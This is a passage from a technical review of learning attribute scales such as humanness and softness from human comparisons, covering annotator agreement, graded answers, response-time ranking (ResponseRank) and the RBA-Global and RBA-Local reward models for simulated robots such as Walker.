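*PhyMotion* (2026), a study of computer-generated videos of people, gives some reason to think that definitions help people agree. Annotators chose which of two videos looked more like a real human action, or called a tie. Their instructions were to consider smoothness, realistic timing and the absence of faults such as teleporting and flickering. In a pilot, two annotators gave the same answer on 96.9 per cent of the pairs they shared. AlignDiff's 86 per cent agreement among three people is equivalent to about 91 per cent between two, even after excluding "equal" answers.

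However, the comparison isn't a fair test of the instructions, because a body that flickers or floats is easier to spot than a slightly stiff gait. The list of faults also narrows the question, much as AlignDiff's rule about falling does, so some of the agreement may be about glitches rather than naturalness.

Written criteria help less when annotators have to combine them into one verdict. *R2S-Eval* (2026) asked three people to choose the better of two robot performances by smoothness, continuity, task completion and force control, but did not tell them whether a smooth failure was better than a jerky one. They judged 200 pairs in each of two settings and were unanimous on 78.5 and 80 per cent. A third of the pairs compared a success with a failure, which should be easy to judge. If the annotators agreed on all of those, they were unanimous on only about 68 and 70 per cent of the rest.

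*Motion-Omni* (2026) handles this better in its rubric for judging the body movements of a talking character. Annotators score rhythm, meaning and naturalness separately, without first forming an overall impression, and may choose a tie. The rubric also states that large movements aren't necessarily natural. An equivalent for Walker might state that a fast walk or a long stride isn't necessarily human.

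Definitions have limits. The shoe workers disagreed with the definition in front of them, and some of the game judges overlooked the words "in the real world". Milani and colleagues suggest asking both versions of an ambiguous question, so that the contrast clarifies each. Example clips would make the meaning more precise, but it would then be the researchers' own.

### More answers for each pair

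Averaging people's ratings gives very reliable scores when they share a standard. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts rated recordings of robots handling objects on a scale from 1 to 10. The reliability coefficient was 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average of ten. By contrast, in the study of gesturing characters by Wolfert and colleagues, one person's rating of human-likeness had a reliability of only 0.14.

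The robot experts had an easier task because they knew whether each attempt had succeeded and had a written rule for ambiguous cases. The rule was to consider completion first, then adjust for smoothness, collisions and efficiency. Giving everyone the same priorities is probably worth copying, but a gait has no outcome like completion to consider first.

Whether repeated labels would improve AlignDiff depends on why its annotators disagree. If each person is right 95 per cent of the time on every pair, a majority vote of three is right 99 per cent of the time. If people agree on the easy pairs and guess on the hard ones, the majority vote on the hard pairs is also a guess, and accuracy stays at 91 per cent. If they disagree about what the word means, extra votes only show more reliably which meaning is more popular.

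Tripling the answers on every pair would also mean judging a third as many pairs for the same money, a serious drawback while the humanness network is still improving with more pairs. It would be cheaper to collect one label for most pairs and many for a small sample. Ten answers on each of 100 pairs would use a quarter of AlignDiff's budget of 4,000 answers. This would show how evenly people split on hard pairs, and asking some people about the same pair twice would distinguish their own uncertainty from stable disagreement between people.

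### Weighting the annotators

Instead of discarding careless workers, researchers can estimate how reliable each one is and weight the answers accordingly. Kovashka and Grauman describe a 2010 method by Welinder and colleagues that models each annotator's competence and bias, then corrects for the bias to recover one true label per image. A simple version for comparisons gives judge $j$ a sensitivity $\beta_j$:

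$$P_j(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (s_A - s_B)}}$$

A judge with sensitivity $\beta_j = 0$ answers at random, and one with a large $\beta_j$ nearly always chooses the higher-scoring clip. If two clips' scores differ by 1, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.41. One answer from the first judge then counts about as much as five from the second.

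The model measures reliability by agreement with the fitted scores, so it can underrate careful judges who interpret the attribute differently from the majority. If most judges look at posture, a careful judge who looks at rhythm gets a low sensitivity and loses influence. The majority's interpretation then gets more weight than its share of the votes, and the cleaner fit hides the disagreement.

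Researchers could avoid this problem with AlignDiff's data, because each worker also answered questions about speed, for which the simulator gives the correct answers. A worker's errors on speed measure carelessness and don't depend on what the worker means by "human". Researchers could therefore set the weights from the speed answers alone and apply them to the humanness answers.

Judges' self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. In the video-game study, the median judge picked the human player 83 per cent of the time against one AI agent and 50 per cent against another, which is no better than chance, but median confidence was the same for both.

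### A separate scale for each group

If people hold a few distinct ideas of an attribute, each idea can have its own scale. Kovashka and Grauman tested this on their twelve words, with an average of 195 workers per word. They arranged the yes-or-no labels in a matrix $L$, with a row for each worker and a column for each image, and approximated it as a product:

$$L \approx A^{\top} I$$

Each column of $A$ describes a worker by a short list of numbers, and each column of $I$ does the same for an image. The numbers are unlabelled but serve as visual cues, such as an open toe or an open heel, and a worker's numbers measure how much each cue matters to that person. The researchers grouped workers with similar numbers, usually into five to ten groups, and trained a classifier for each group by adjusting one trained on data from all the workers.

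Averaged over the twelve words, the group classifiers correctly predicted individual workers' image labels 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for the classifier trained on everybody. Adjusting that general classifier to each worker raised its accuracy to 66.8 per cent. Training on one worker's labels alone gave 62.1 per cent, because ten or so labels are too few to learn from. People seem to differ in ways they share with others, so it works better to train a classifier on a group than on everybody or on one person.

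The benefit was 8 points for "open" shoes, where some people look at the toe and others at the heel, but less than 1 point for "rustic" scenes. The researchers picked words they expected to be ambiguous, so an average attribute would probably gain less. Comparisons might also gain less than yes-or-no labels, because two people can agree on which shoe is more ornate but disagree on whether it counts as "ornate".

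Grouping also requires people to judge the same material. In this study, about a fifth of the possible worker–image combinations had a label. AlignDiff's main collection has no such overlap, so the method would not work there. A new user also has to answer some questions before the system can choose a scale.

### Splitting the attribute

A more direct approach is to replace the vague question with several narrower ones. For Walker, these might be about posture, evenness between the legs, rhythm and stability. The answers then show where people disagree, and so which definition to work on first. *MotionInsight* (2026), a study of moving objects in generated videos, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It found 0.80 for whether an object stays the same, 0.74 for physical plausibility and 0.68 for continuity of motion.

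Narrower questions still leave some vagueness. When the same study asked annotators to tick the causes of a failure, two annotators both ticked, on average, 61 per cent of the causes that either had ticked.

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) tested whether judgements on separate criteria contain useful information that an overall verdict misses. Fifty people compared five self-driving policies on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk, and also said which car they would rather ride in. Policy C won the overall vote and also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers used to combine the criteria into a single score.

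The researchers then used the separate answers to design two new policies that each switched at random between the original five. They specified which combinations of results would be acceptable, with an emphasis on avoiding collisions, rather than weighting the criteria, and searched for the mixture that came closest to those combinations. In a second round, 66 per cent of 41 people preferred one of the mixtures to policy C, but 71 per cent preferred C to the other mixture.

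The separate answers contained information that the overall vote had missed, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers. The evidence is also modest, because a vote of 27 to 14 has about a 3 per cent chance of arising from an even split, and the researchers had two attempts.

A system with target strengths avoids most of the recombination problem, because the user sets a level for each quality. However, it requires more questions per pair, and the list of qualities may omit whatever makes a walk look alive. Researchers could also ask the overall humanness question and check how well the narrower scores predict the answers. If they predict them poorly, the list is missing something.

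Splitting the question seems the most promising of these remedies for humanness, because it suits both the limp in the middle of AlignDiff's scale and the dozen pairs on which people chose opposite walks. Asking the same people the single question and the split questions about the same clips would test this directly.

### Asking what people want

When judges say which clip they *want*, their answers also depend on what they believe the agent can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to copy the clip imperfectly should choose the inland road, even if nothing goes wrong in either clip.

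They tested this on three groups of 46, drawn from the 146 people who passed their filter. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, one watched it drift across lanes and crash, and one watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

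A question about what a clip shows should be less affected by this, since a belief about next week's driving is irrelevant to which car is faster now. Humanness may be an exception. Milani and colleagues suspect that their less accurate judges attributed smooth movement to a machine because they expected an AI agent to move more perfectly than a person. A judge with that belief could mark a smooth walk as less human, and would do so more often as robots improve.

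## Measuring how large a difference is

A single answer doesn't show how large a difference is, and each pair in AlignDiff's main collection has only one answer. The strength model still gives every clip a score, and a user who asks for a humanness of 0.6 instead of 0.4 relies on the distances between those scores.

### Spacing from single answers

A network learns something about how far apart scores should be even when each pair is judged only once, because it gives similar clips similar scores. Suppose the training data include 40 pairs that compare an upright walk with a slightly stooped one, with different clips each time. If annotators call the upright walk more human in 30 of the 40 pairs, the loss is lowest when the upright walk scores about 1.10 higher, the same gap as if 40 people had judged one pair and split 30 to 10.

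This works only if the answers sometimes conflict. If annotators always choose a steady walk over a fall, their answers set no upper limit on the gap. It also fails if the network memorises individual pairs, because it can fit each of the ten unusual answers exactly instead of fitting a compromise. If annotators disagree because they mean different things by "human", the gap shrinks even though everybody sees a large difference.

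Chains of comparisons also carry information about the size of a difference. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C has to be larger than either of the other two. A clip's score therefore depends partly on clips it was never compared with. If no comparisons link two groups of clips, the gap between the groups can't be estimated this way. A simulation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports comparing a wider range of items. It used an existing reward model in place of human annotators to judge 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Training on pairs of answers to different prompts worked better than training on pairs from the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were very similar.

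The last source of spacing is the smoothness of the network. Its output usually changes gradually as its input changes, so a walk whose postures and speeds lie between those of two others tends to get a score between theirs. With scripted labels, which never conflict, the spacing comes from smoothness and chains alone. But the network is smooth with respect to the simulator's numbers, and a small change in those numbers may look large to a person. For example, a two-frame hitch barely changes the input but can ruin a walk. A different network, or a stronger penalty on its weights, could also space the same clips differently without contradicting any answer.

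### Graded answers

An annotator can simply say how large the difference is, by choosing "slightly more" or "much more". There are two common ways to use such a grade $m$ when A wins, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a gap into a probability:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(s_A - s_B - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \ln \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

The margin version requires a wider gap between the two scores when the grade is higher. With a margin of 3, two items whose scores differ by 3 incur a loss of 0.69, the same as two equal scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing them apart. The scaled version counts an answer with a grade of 3 as if the annotator had given it three times. This gives clear differences more influence but doesn't specify how wide any gap should be.

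In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers and said whether one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They could not call a tie. They often disagreed about the grade or the winner. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger disagreements counting more. The researchers then averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, and dropped pairs where even those grades were far apart or where the average rounded to zero, meaning no preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, though some rise was inevitable because these steps remove disagreement.

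About 6,800 pairs remained for training. The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Ignoring the grades and using the margin loss both gave a score of 91.5, while the scaled loss gave 92.7. When training started from a model already trained on ratings of single answers, the three scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. Both times, the scaled loss scored about a point higher than ignoring the grades. But RewardBench only checks which answer gets the higher score, so this gain doesn't show that the gaps between scores are the right size.

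Grades seem to matter less when there are many comparisons. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million, with four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". A small margin raised the accuracy of the helpfulness model from 62.5 to 63.0 per cent, and a margin three times as large gave 62.9. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which would be a serious drawback on an attribute scale because users may ask for any level, including the middle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

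#### Learning where the grades begin

Both losses require someone to choose a value for "much better" in advance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns these values during training. The model adds random noise to the gap between two scores, and the annotator's answer depends on which thresholds the result passes. It extends the Rao–Kupper model of ties, which has a single threshold for "no difference".

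Graded answers can distinguish wide gaps even when almost all annotators favour the same side. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If A scores 2 above B, the model predicts that 27 per cent of annotators will call A much better, 35 per cent better and 20 per cent slightly better, and that the other 18 per cent will see no difference or choose B. If the gap widens to 4, the share who favour A rises only from 82 to 97 per cent, but the share who answer "much better" rises from 27 to 73 per cent.

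The thresholds don't fix the unit of the scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every score gap falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further. They add a penalty to stop this growth. The unit hardly matters if the scale is later compressed to run from 0 to 1, as long as the relative distances are right.

On 448 held-out pairs from the HelpSteer2 data, the model predicted the exact grade for 30 per cent and came within one grade for 73 per cent. If those pairs have the same mix of grades as the full collection, a program that always answered "no difference" would be exactly right for 22 per cent and within one grade for 55 per cent. So the model learned something about the size of a difference, but not much. Models trained with the margin, the scaled loss or fixed win percentages for each grade came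 within one grade less often than that program would, even after thresholds were fitted to their scores.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked the worse answer higher, the mean gap between the two scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. This is harder to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds may have shrunk all the model's scores. A fair comparison would divide the size of each error by the typical gap between that model's scores. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But on RewardBench, the threshold method was the best way of using the HelpSteer2 grades for only one of the three language models they tried.

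Researchers have not agreed on one method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the scaled loss, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the most common practice is to discard the grades.

Grades also bring back a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, since annotators may use words like "slightly" and "much" differently. An alternative is to ask which of two differences is larger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes this approach for chatbot answers, with a language model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. For Walker, an annotator would watch two pairs of walks and say which pair differs more in humanness. Each answer would require watching four clips, but annotators wouldn't have to agree on what "slightly" means.

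Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 proof by Suppes and Winet that, under certain conditions, the order of all the differences is enough to determine the scores, apart from the zero point and the unit. For example, if three walks are ranked by softness and the gap from the middle walk to the softest is larger than the gap from the heaviest to the middle, the middle walk must lie in the lower half of the range. With more walks, each answer about which gap is larger narrows the possible scores further.

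### Agreement among annotators

A wide gap should also make people agree more. Kaufmann and colleagues measured agreement on MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers with four annotations each. They scored a clear preference for one answer as 1, a slight preference as 0.5, and a tie as 0, with negative scores for preferring the other answer. They then averaged the four scores. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A, and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is (1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5.

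Measuring agreement requires several answers per pair, whereas AlignDiff limits the labelling work mainly by collecting only one. Both agreement and the gap learned from single answers shrink when people interpret the attribute differently.

### Response time

Response time costs nothing extra, because software can record it with every answer. The usual explanation of why fast answers suggest large differences is the drift–diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence until the running total reaches a barrier on one side or the other. A larger difference makes the total drift faster towards the correct barrier. With drift $v$, barriers at a distance $a$ on either side of the start, and noise of standard size, the chance of choosing the stronger clip and the average decision time are

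$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $a = 1$, a drift of 0.5 gives the expected answer 73 per cent of the time, after an average of 0.92 units. A drift of 2 gives it 98 per cent of the time after 0.48 units, and a drift of 4 gives it 99.97 per cent of the time after 0.25. Raising the drift from 2 to 4 therefore hardly changes the answers but roughly halves the time. This makes response times most useful where people nearly always agree, which is where Bradley–Terry scores are least reliable. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds this model into the loss. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the paper shows that the usual method's error grows exponentially with the size of the weights, while the new method's error grows only linearly. The tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

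Response times depend on more than the size of the difference. Some people are quicker or less cautious than others, and the same person slows down when tired. Long texts take longer to read. Someone who clicks without looking answers very fast, which can be mistaken for certainty. Two very different options can also take a long time to compare if each is better in some important way. For example, an annotator might hesitate between a walk with good posture and one with good rhythm.

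### How ResponseRank works

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of reasonably similar comparisons. The simplest grouping is by annotator, so that a slow person's response times are ranked only against each other. Researchers can also group by other things that affect response time, such as text length.

Within each group, a program writes every comparison with the winner first and sorts the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest. The fastest should have the largest difference in score. The program then adds an artificial entry, called an *anchor*, at the bottom of the list and fixes its difference at 0. Every real comparison ranks above the anchor, so the network is rewarded for giving each winner a higher score than the loser.

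The network scores the items as usual, and $d_k$ is the score of the winner minus the score of the loser in comparison $k$. To turn these differences into the probability of a whole ranking, ResponseRank uses the Plackett–Luce model. This model builds the list from the top, and at each place picks an entry with a chance proportional to $\exp(d)$ from those still left. For two comparisons, with the faster one first, the probability is

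$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since $e^0 = 1$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the network predicts a difference of 2 for the fast comparison and 1 for the slow one, the loss is 0.72. If it predicts 1 for the fast one and 2 for the slow one, the loss rises to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because the network scores each winner above its loser.

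If a group holds a single comparison, it competes only with the anchor, and the probability becomes $e^{d}/(e^{d}+1)$, the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers can therefore include answers with no recorded time by putting each in its own group.

The method uses only the order of the differences, so it still doesn't determine their size. Multiplying every correctly ordered difference by ten makes the ranking more probable. As with single answers, the final spacing depends on many overlapping comparisons and on how smooth the network is.

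### A score for spacing

To check whether a model has learned spacing, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation. It takes pairs of items with known true scores $u$ and predicted scores $\hat u$, and correlates the sizes of their differences:

$$\text{PDC} = \operatorname{corr}\big(|u_i - u_j|,\; |\hat u_i - \hat u_j|\big)$$

Suppose three walks, A, B and C, have true softness values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. One model spaces them evenly, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Another puts B even further above its true value, with scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

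| Pair | True difference | Even spacing | Middle walk too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| PDC | 1 | 0.61 | −0.26 |

For the evenly spaced model, we first subtract the mean of 0.53 from every true and predicted difference. Multiplying the true and predicted results for each pair and adding the products gives 0.107. The squared results add up to 0.287 for the true differences and 0.107 for the predicted ones. The correlation is therefore 0.107 divided by the square root of 0.287 × 0.107, which is 0.61.

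Both models put the walks in the right order, so they have the same ordinary accuracy. A model that reversed the order but kept the distances would still have a PDC of 1, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend using PDC alongside accuracy. Changing the zero point or the unit of either set of scores doesn't change the PDC.

A PDC of 0 is too low a baseline for a model that has learned nothing about distance, although Kaufmann and colleagues use it as one. The evenly spaced scores in the table reflect only the order of the walks, yet they get a PDC of 0.61, because the first and last walks are bound to be the furthest apart. When the researchers shuffled the predicted differences between pairs, the PDC fell to 0, but a model that gives each item one score usually can't produce differences like the shuffled ones.

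### What ResponseRank achieved

The first tests used artificial items with simulated choices and response times. Each training set had 50 comparisons in five groups, and the researchers multiplied the times in each group by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. ResponseRank matched the accuracy of plain Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the data, or roughly 31 to 42 comparisons. It needed the least data when the simulated times followed the true differences exactly and the most when a drift–diffusion process generated them.

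With exact times and all the comparisons, ResponseRank outperformed Bradley–Terry only when it used the groups. Its PDC was 0.67 with the groups and 0.42 without them, compared with 0.53 for Bradley–Terry. When the times were shuffled, ResponseRank did worse than Bradley–Terry, which uses no times. Its PDC fell to 0.27 and its accuracy to 69 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for Bradley–Terry.

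ResponseRank's higher PDC may simply reflect a better ordering. With 60 per cent of the data, ResponseRank had an accuracy of 77.5 per cent and a PDC of 0.54, while Bradley–Terry had 77.7 per cent and 0.53 with all the data. So at about the same accuracy, the two methods were about equally good at estimating distances. Using response times made learning more efficient, but these figures don't show that it specifically improved the distance estimates.

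Real response times failed on MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen annotation per pair, tested them on RewardBench 2, and averaged each figure over 30 runs.

| Signal used for the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement of four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
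| Random order | 47.7 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random. The recorded times covered the whole annotation task, including extra questions and written justifications, and depended heavily on the length of the text. For a typical annotator, the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. The gain from ranking by stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance. One reason is that ranking requires comparisons with different strength grades, and a third of the comparisons had none with the other grade to be ranked against.

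Agreement clearly helped, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But it used four answers per pair where Bradley–Terry used one, so it needed nearly three times as many answers in total. The extra answers don't explain the whole gain, because giving Bradley–Terry the average of all four as its target didn't improve its score.

In the control experiments, a program instead of people compared clips of simulated robots and cars by their true reward, and the size of the difference in reward determined the ranking. The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards, with five runs per task. For Walker, the policy trained with ResponseRank reached a higher peak than the one trained with Bradley–Terry (3,742 against 2,961) but finished slightly lower (2,364 against 2,532), and the runs varied too much to show which method was better. ResponseRank finished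 ahead on the other three tasks, most consistently when a car had to merge into traffic. All of these results relied on exact reward differences, which no annotator could provide.

### From preferences to attributes

ResponseRank's formulas would work unchanged for an attribute such as humanness, with a humanness score in place of utility. The response times would have to come from asking which walk *looks* more human, because someone asked which walk they want may react instantly to a slight limp, even if the difference in humanness is small. Each attribute would also need its own response time. AlignDiff's workers answered five questions about each Walker pair, so a single time for the whole page would be a poor measure of the difference in any one attribute.

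With video, response time also depends on when the difference appears. If a robot stumbles in the third second, nobody can answer quickly, however large the difference. It would help to loop the clips, accept an answer at any moment, and group the comparisons by when the difference first becomes visible, though for humanness that moment is a matter of judgement. Making people watch both clips to the end before they answer wouldn't solve the problem, because many would already have decided and the recorded time would only measure how fast they clicked.

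A ranking should also include "equal" answers, because they are direct evidence of a small difference. ResponseRank discards ties, but AlignDiff's workers answered "equal" on roughly one speed question in eight. A ranking could put these answers next to the anchor.

Researchers could test these methods on speed before relying on them for humanness. The simulator measures the true difference in speed for every pair, so they could check whether each annotator answers faster when the difference is larger, and calculate the PDC of the learned speed scores without approximating the true values. They could also test graded answers on the same pairs by adding "slightly" and "much" to the question. Graded answers look like the better place to start, because real response times did so poorly on MultiPref.

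## Turning attribute scores into a reward

Once a strength model can score any clip for softness, the simplest reward is the score itself. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest total score, so the agent becomes as soft as possible. Walker might creep forward in tiny steps or stop altogether to avoid hard footfalls, but an owner who wants a quieter robot at night still wants it to cross the room.

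Reversing the sign of the reward only sends the agent to the other extreme. Weighting several attributes against each other doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Walker has three possible walks, with softness and speed of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 1), and the user wants the middle one. If the reward is a weighted sum, no positive weights give the middle walk the highest reward. The average reward of the two extreme walks exceeds the middle walk's reward by a tenth of the weight on speed, so at least one of the extremes always scores higher.

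Maximising the score does less harm when the attribute is humanness, since most users want a level near the top. But the agent may then find movements that are unlike any in the recordings and that the network mistakenly scores highly.

The reward should be highest at the target strength and fall on both sides of it. If the softness target is 0.6, walks at 0.4 and 0.8 should get equally low rewards. A program could score the whole clip at the end of each attempt and give a reward that shrinks with the distance from the target. Guan and colleagues considered this but note that such rewards are usually hard to optimise. The agent would get one number for the whole attempt, with no sign of which steps helped. They wanted a reward for every state, and proposed two ways to learn one.

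### RBA-Global

The first method is RBA-Global. "RBA" stands for Relative Behavioral Attributes, and "Global" refers to the strength model's use of one scale per attribute to rank all behaviour. The reward model is a second network, $r(s, v)$, that takes a single state $s$ and a list of target strengths $v$. Its training labels come from the strength model in four steps.

1. A program draws three clips at random from the recordings and scores each one on every attribute.
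2. The scores of the first clip become the target.
3. The program measures how far each of the other two clips is from that target. The nearer clip wins, unless the two distances are almost equal, in which case the pair gets no order.
4. The reward model trains on this label as if a person had given it.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one. For a target of (0.8, 0.6), a clip that scores (0.7, 0.5) is at a distance of

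$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.14$$

and a clip that scores (0.9, 0.2) is at a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.41$$

so the first clip wins. If the target changes to (0.9, 0.3), the distances become 0.28 and 0.10, and the second clip wins. The reward model sees the same two clips with opposite labels, and has to use the target to tell the cases apart. In this way one network can hold a different reward for every request.

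Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, now for the chance that clip $\tau_1$ is nearer the target than clip $\tau_2$:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ nearer} \mid v) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_1} r(s, v)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_1} r(s, v) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_2} r(s, v)}$$

This stage needs no human judgments, and just 200 clips give nearly four million combinations of a target and a pair to label. Taking the target from a real clip guarantees that the robot can produce that combination of strengths. However, any error in the strength model passes into these labels.

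Adding up a reward for each state also limits what the reward model can express. Suppose the target speed is 0.5, one clip is slow throughout (0) and another is fast throughout (1). A third clip joins half of the slow one to half of the fast one. Its overall speed is 0.5, so it is labelled as better than both. But its total reward is the average of their totals, so it can't be higher than both. This limit is useful for speed, because a user who asks for half speed doesn't want a robot that alternates between standing and sprinting. It could be a problem for leg preference, one of AlignDiff's attributes. A normal walk is in the middle of that scale because the two legs take turns, and its states partly resemble those of walks that favour the left or the right leg.

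### Attributes with different ranges

The worked example assumed that both attributes run from 0 to 1. Guan and colleagues' formula uses raw scores, which they limit to between −20 and 20 but don't otherwise put on a common range. An attribute with widely spread scores then dominates the distance.

Suppose softness runs from −2 to 2 and step size from −20 to 20, and the target is a softness of 1 and a step size of 10. Clip A has the right step size but a softness of −2, the heaviest walk in the collection. Clip B has the right softness but a step size of 14. The distances from the target are 3 for A and 4 for B, so A counts as the better match. Rescaling both attributes to run from 0 to 1 changes the distances to 0.75 for A and 0.10 for B, which makes B the better match by a wide margin. A reward model trained on the raw labels would therefore give little weight to the requested softness.

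This may have mattered little in their experiments. Scripted labels never conflict, so training tends to push every attribute's scores outwards to the same limit. Human labellers agree less on humanness than on speed, so training on their labels would give humanness a narrower range of raw scores. The reward would then give too little weight to the attribute that most needs human judgement.

Rescaling every attribute to run from 0 to 1, as Dong and colleagues do, removes this bias. But a change of a tenth of the speed range then counts as much as a change of a tenth of the humanness range, even if people notice only the change in speed. A better unit might be the smallest change that most people can see in each attribute.

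RBA-Global also needs a target for every attribute. Someone who cares only about softness still has to accept some target for step size, and the reward penalises walks that miss it. When Dong and colleagues rebuilt this reward to compare it with AlignDiff, they added their mask, which excludes attributes the user doesn't care about.

### Asking for more or less

Few users would know that they want a softness of 0.6. RBA-Global instead shows them a clip and lets them ask for more or less of an attribute. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) describe an earlier interactive use of relative attributes, to guide an image search.

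A program turns these requests into a target by binary search. It starts with the lowest and highest scores in the recordings and shows behaviour for the midpoint. If the user asks for more, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit, and if the user asks for less, it becomes the new upper limit. For a user who wants a softness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search could go like this:

| Shown | Request | Remaining range |
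|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Softer | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Less soft | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Satisfied | – |

Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it to a sixteenth.

The program never revisits a limit, so mistakes are permanent. If the same user had asked for less at 0.5, the range would have become 0 to 0.5, and later requests for more would have moved the level towards 0.5 but never past it. The final error, the distance between the level on screen and the level the user wanted, would be 0.1. A mistake therefore causes little error when the level shown is close to the one the user wants, but a careless click at 0.5 by someone who wants 0.9 causes an error of 0.4. A program could correct such mistakes by reopening a limit when the user's requests keep moving the level towards it.

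AlignDiff accepts spoken-style requests such as "Please move faster", which a language model matches to the nearest of a set of stored instructions. A request for more moves the target score halfway to 1, and a request for less halves it. The program doesn't keep upper and lower limits on the target, so repeated requests can't narrow it down to the level the user wants. A user who starts at 0.5 and wants 0.6 gets 0.75, 0.375, 0.69 and 0.34, and ends up alternating between about two-thirds and one-third. Dong and colleagues call the approach relatively simple. A user can avoid the problem by setting the number directly.

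Binary search also works only if the agent reliably shows more of an attribute when given a higher target, and if changing one attribute doesn't disturb another that the user has already settled.

### RBA-Local

The second method, RBA-Local, learns how to edit a clip and does not use attribute scores. Guan and colleagues point out that users of RBA-Global never handle the scores themselves, and that its list of targets grows with every new attribute. RBA-Local's reward model takes a state, an attribute, a direction (more or less) and the clip the user has just watched, called the anchor. It should give the highest total reward to a clip that differs from the anchor by a small but noticeable amount in the requested direction and is otherwise the same.

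The training data are pairs of an anchor and a correct edit, such as a walk and a slightly softer version of it. For each pair, a program draws other clips at random from the recordings to serve as wrong answers. Some differ too much from the anchor, some differ in the wrong attribute and a few barely differ at all. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one state at a time, condenses the anchor into a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as input with every state. The loss is again Bradley–Terry, with the correct edit as the winner.

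Because the model handles one attribute at a time, developers can add attributes without changing its inputs, and differing ranges don't arise. But the data is harder to collect. RBA-Global can use any varied set of clips, whereas this method needs pairs that differ slightly in one attribute and hardly at all in the rest. People may also disagree about what counts as a small but noticeable change. The search is slower too, because each request moves the behaviour by one small step. If a scale has ten noticeable levels, going from one end to the other takes nine requests, while binary search needs three or four. Without scores, users also can't ask for 0.9 directly or save a favourite setting as a number.

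### What the experiments found

Guan and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total:

- Walker: step size and softness.
- A robot arm that lifts objects: speed and instability.
- A car that changes lanes: sharpness of steering and distance to the following car.
- A snake that moves by folding and stretching: width of its bends, compression and speed.

For each task they drew 20 combinations of strengths that didn't occur in the recordings, and counted how many answers a user needed to reach each one. A trial succeeded if the behaviour came close enough to the target, with a tolerance that divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. It failed if this hadn't happened after 500 answers.

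The baseline was ordinary preference learning from pairs of clips. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with the average number of answers in those trials in brackets. The "language" versions receive each attribute as a sentence embedding instead of an index.

| Method | Lane change | Arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95 (4.0) | 100 (2.8) | 85 (4.2) | 100 (3.8) |
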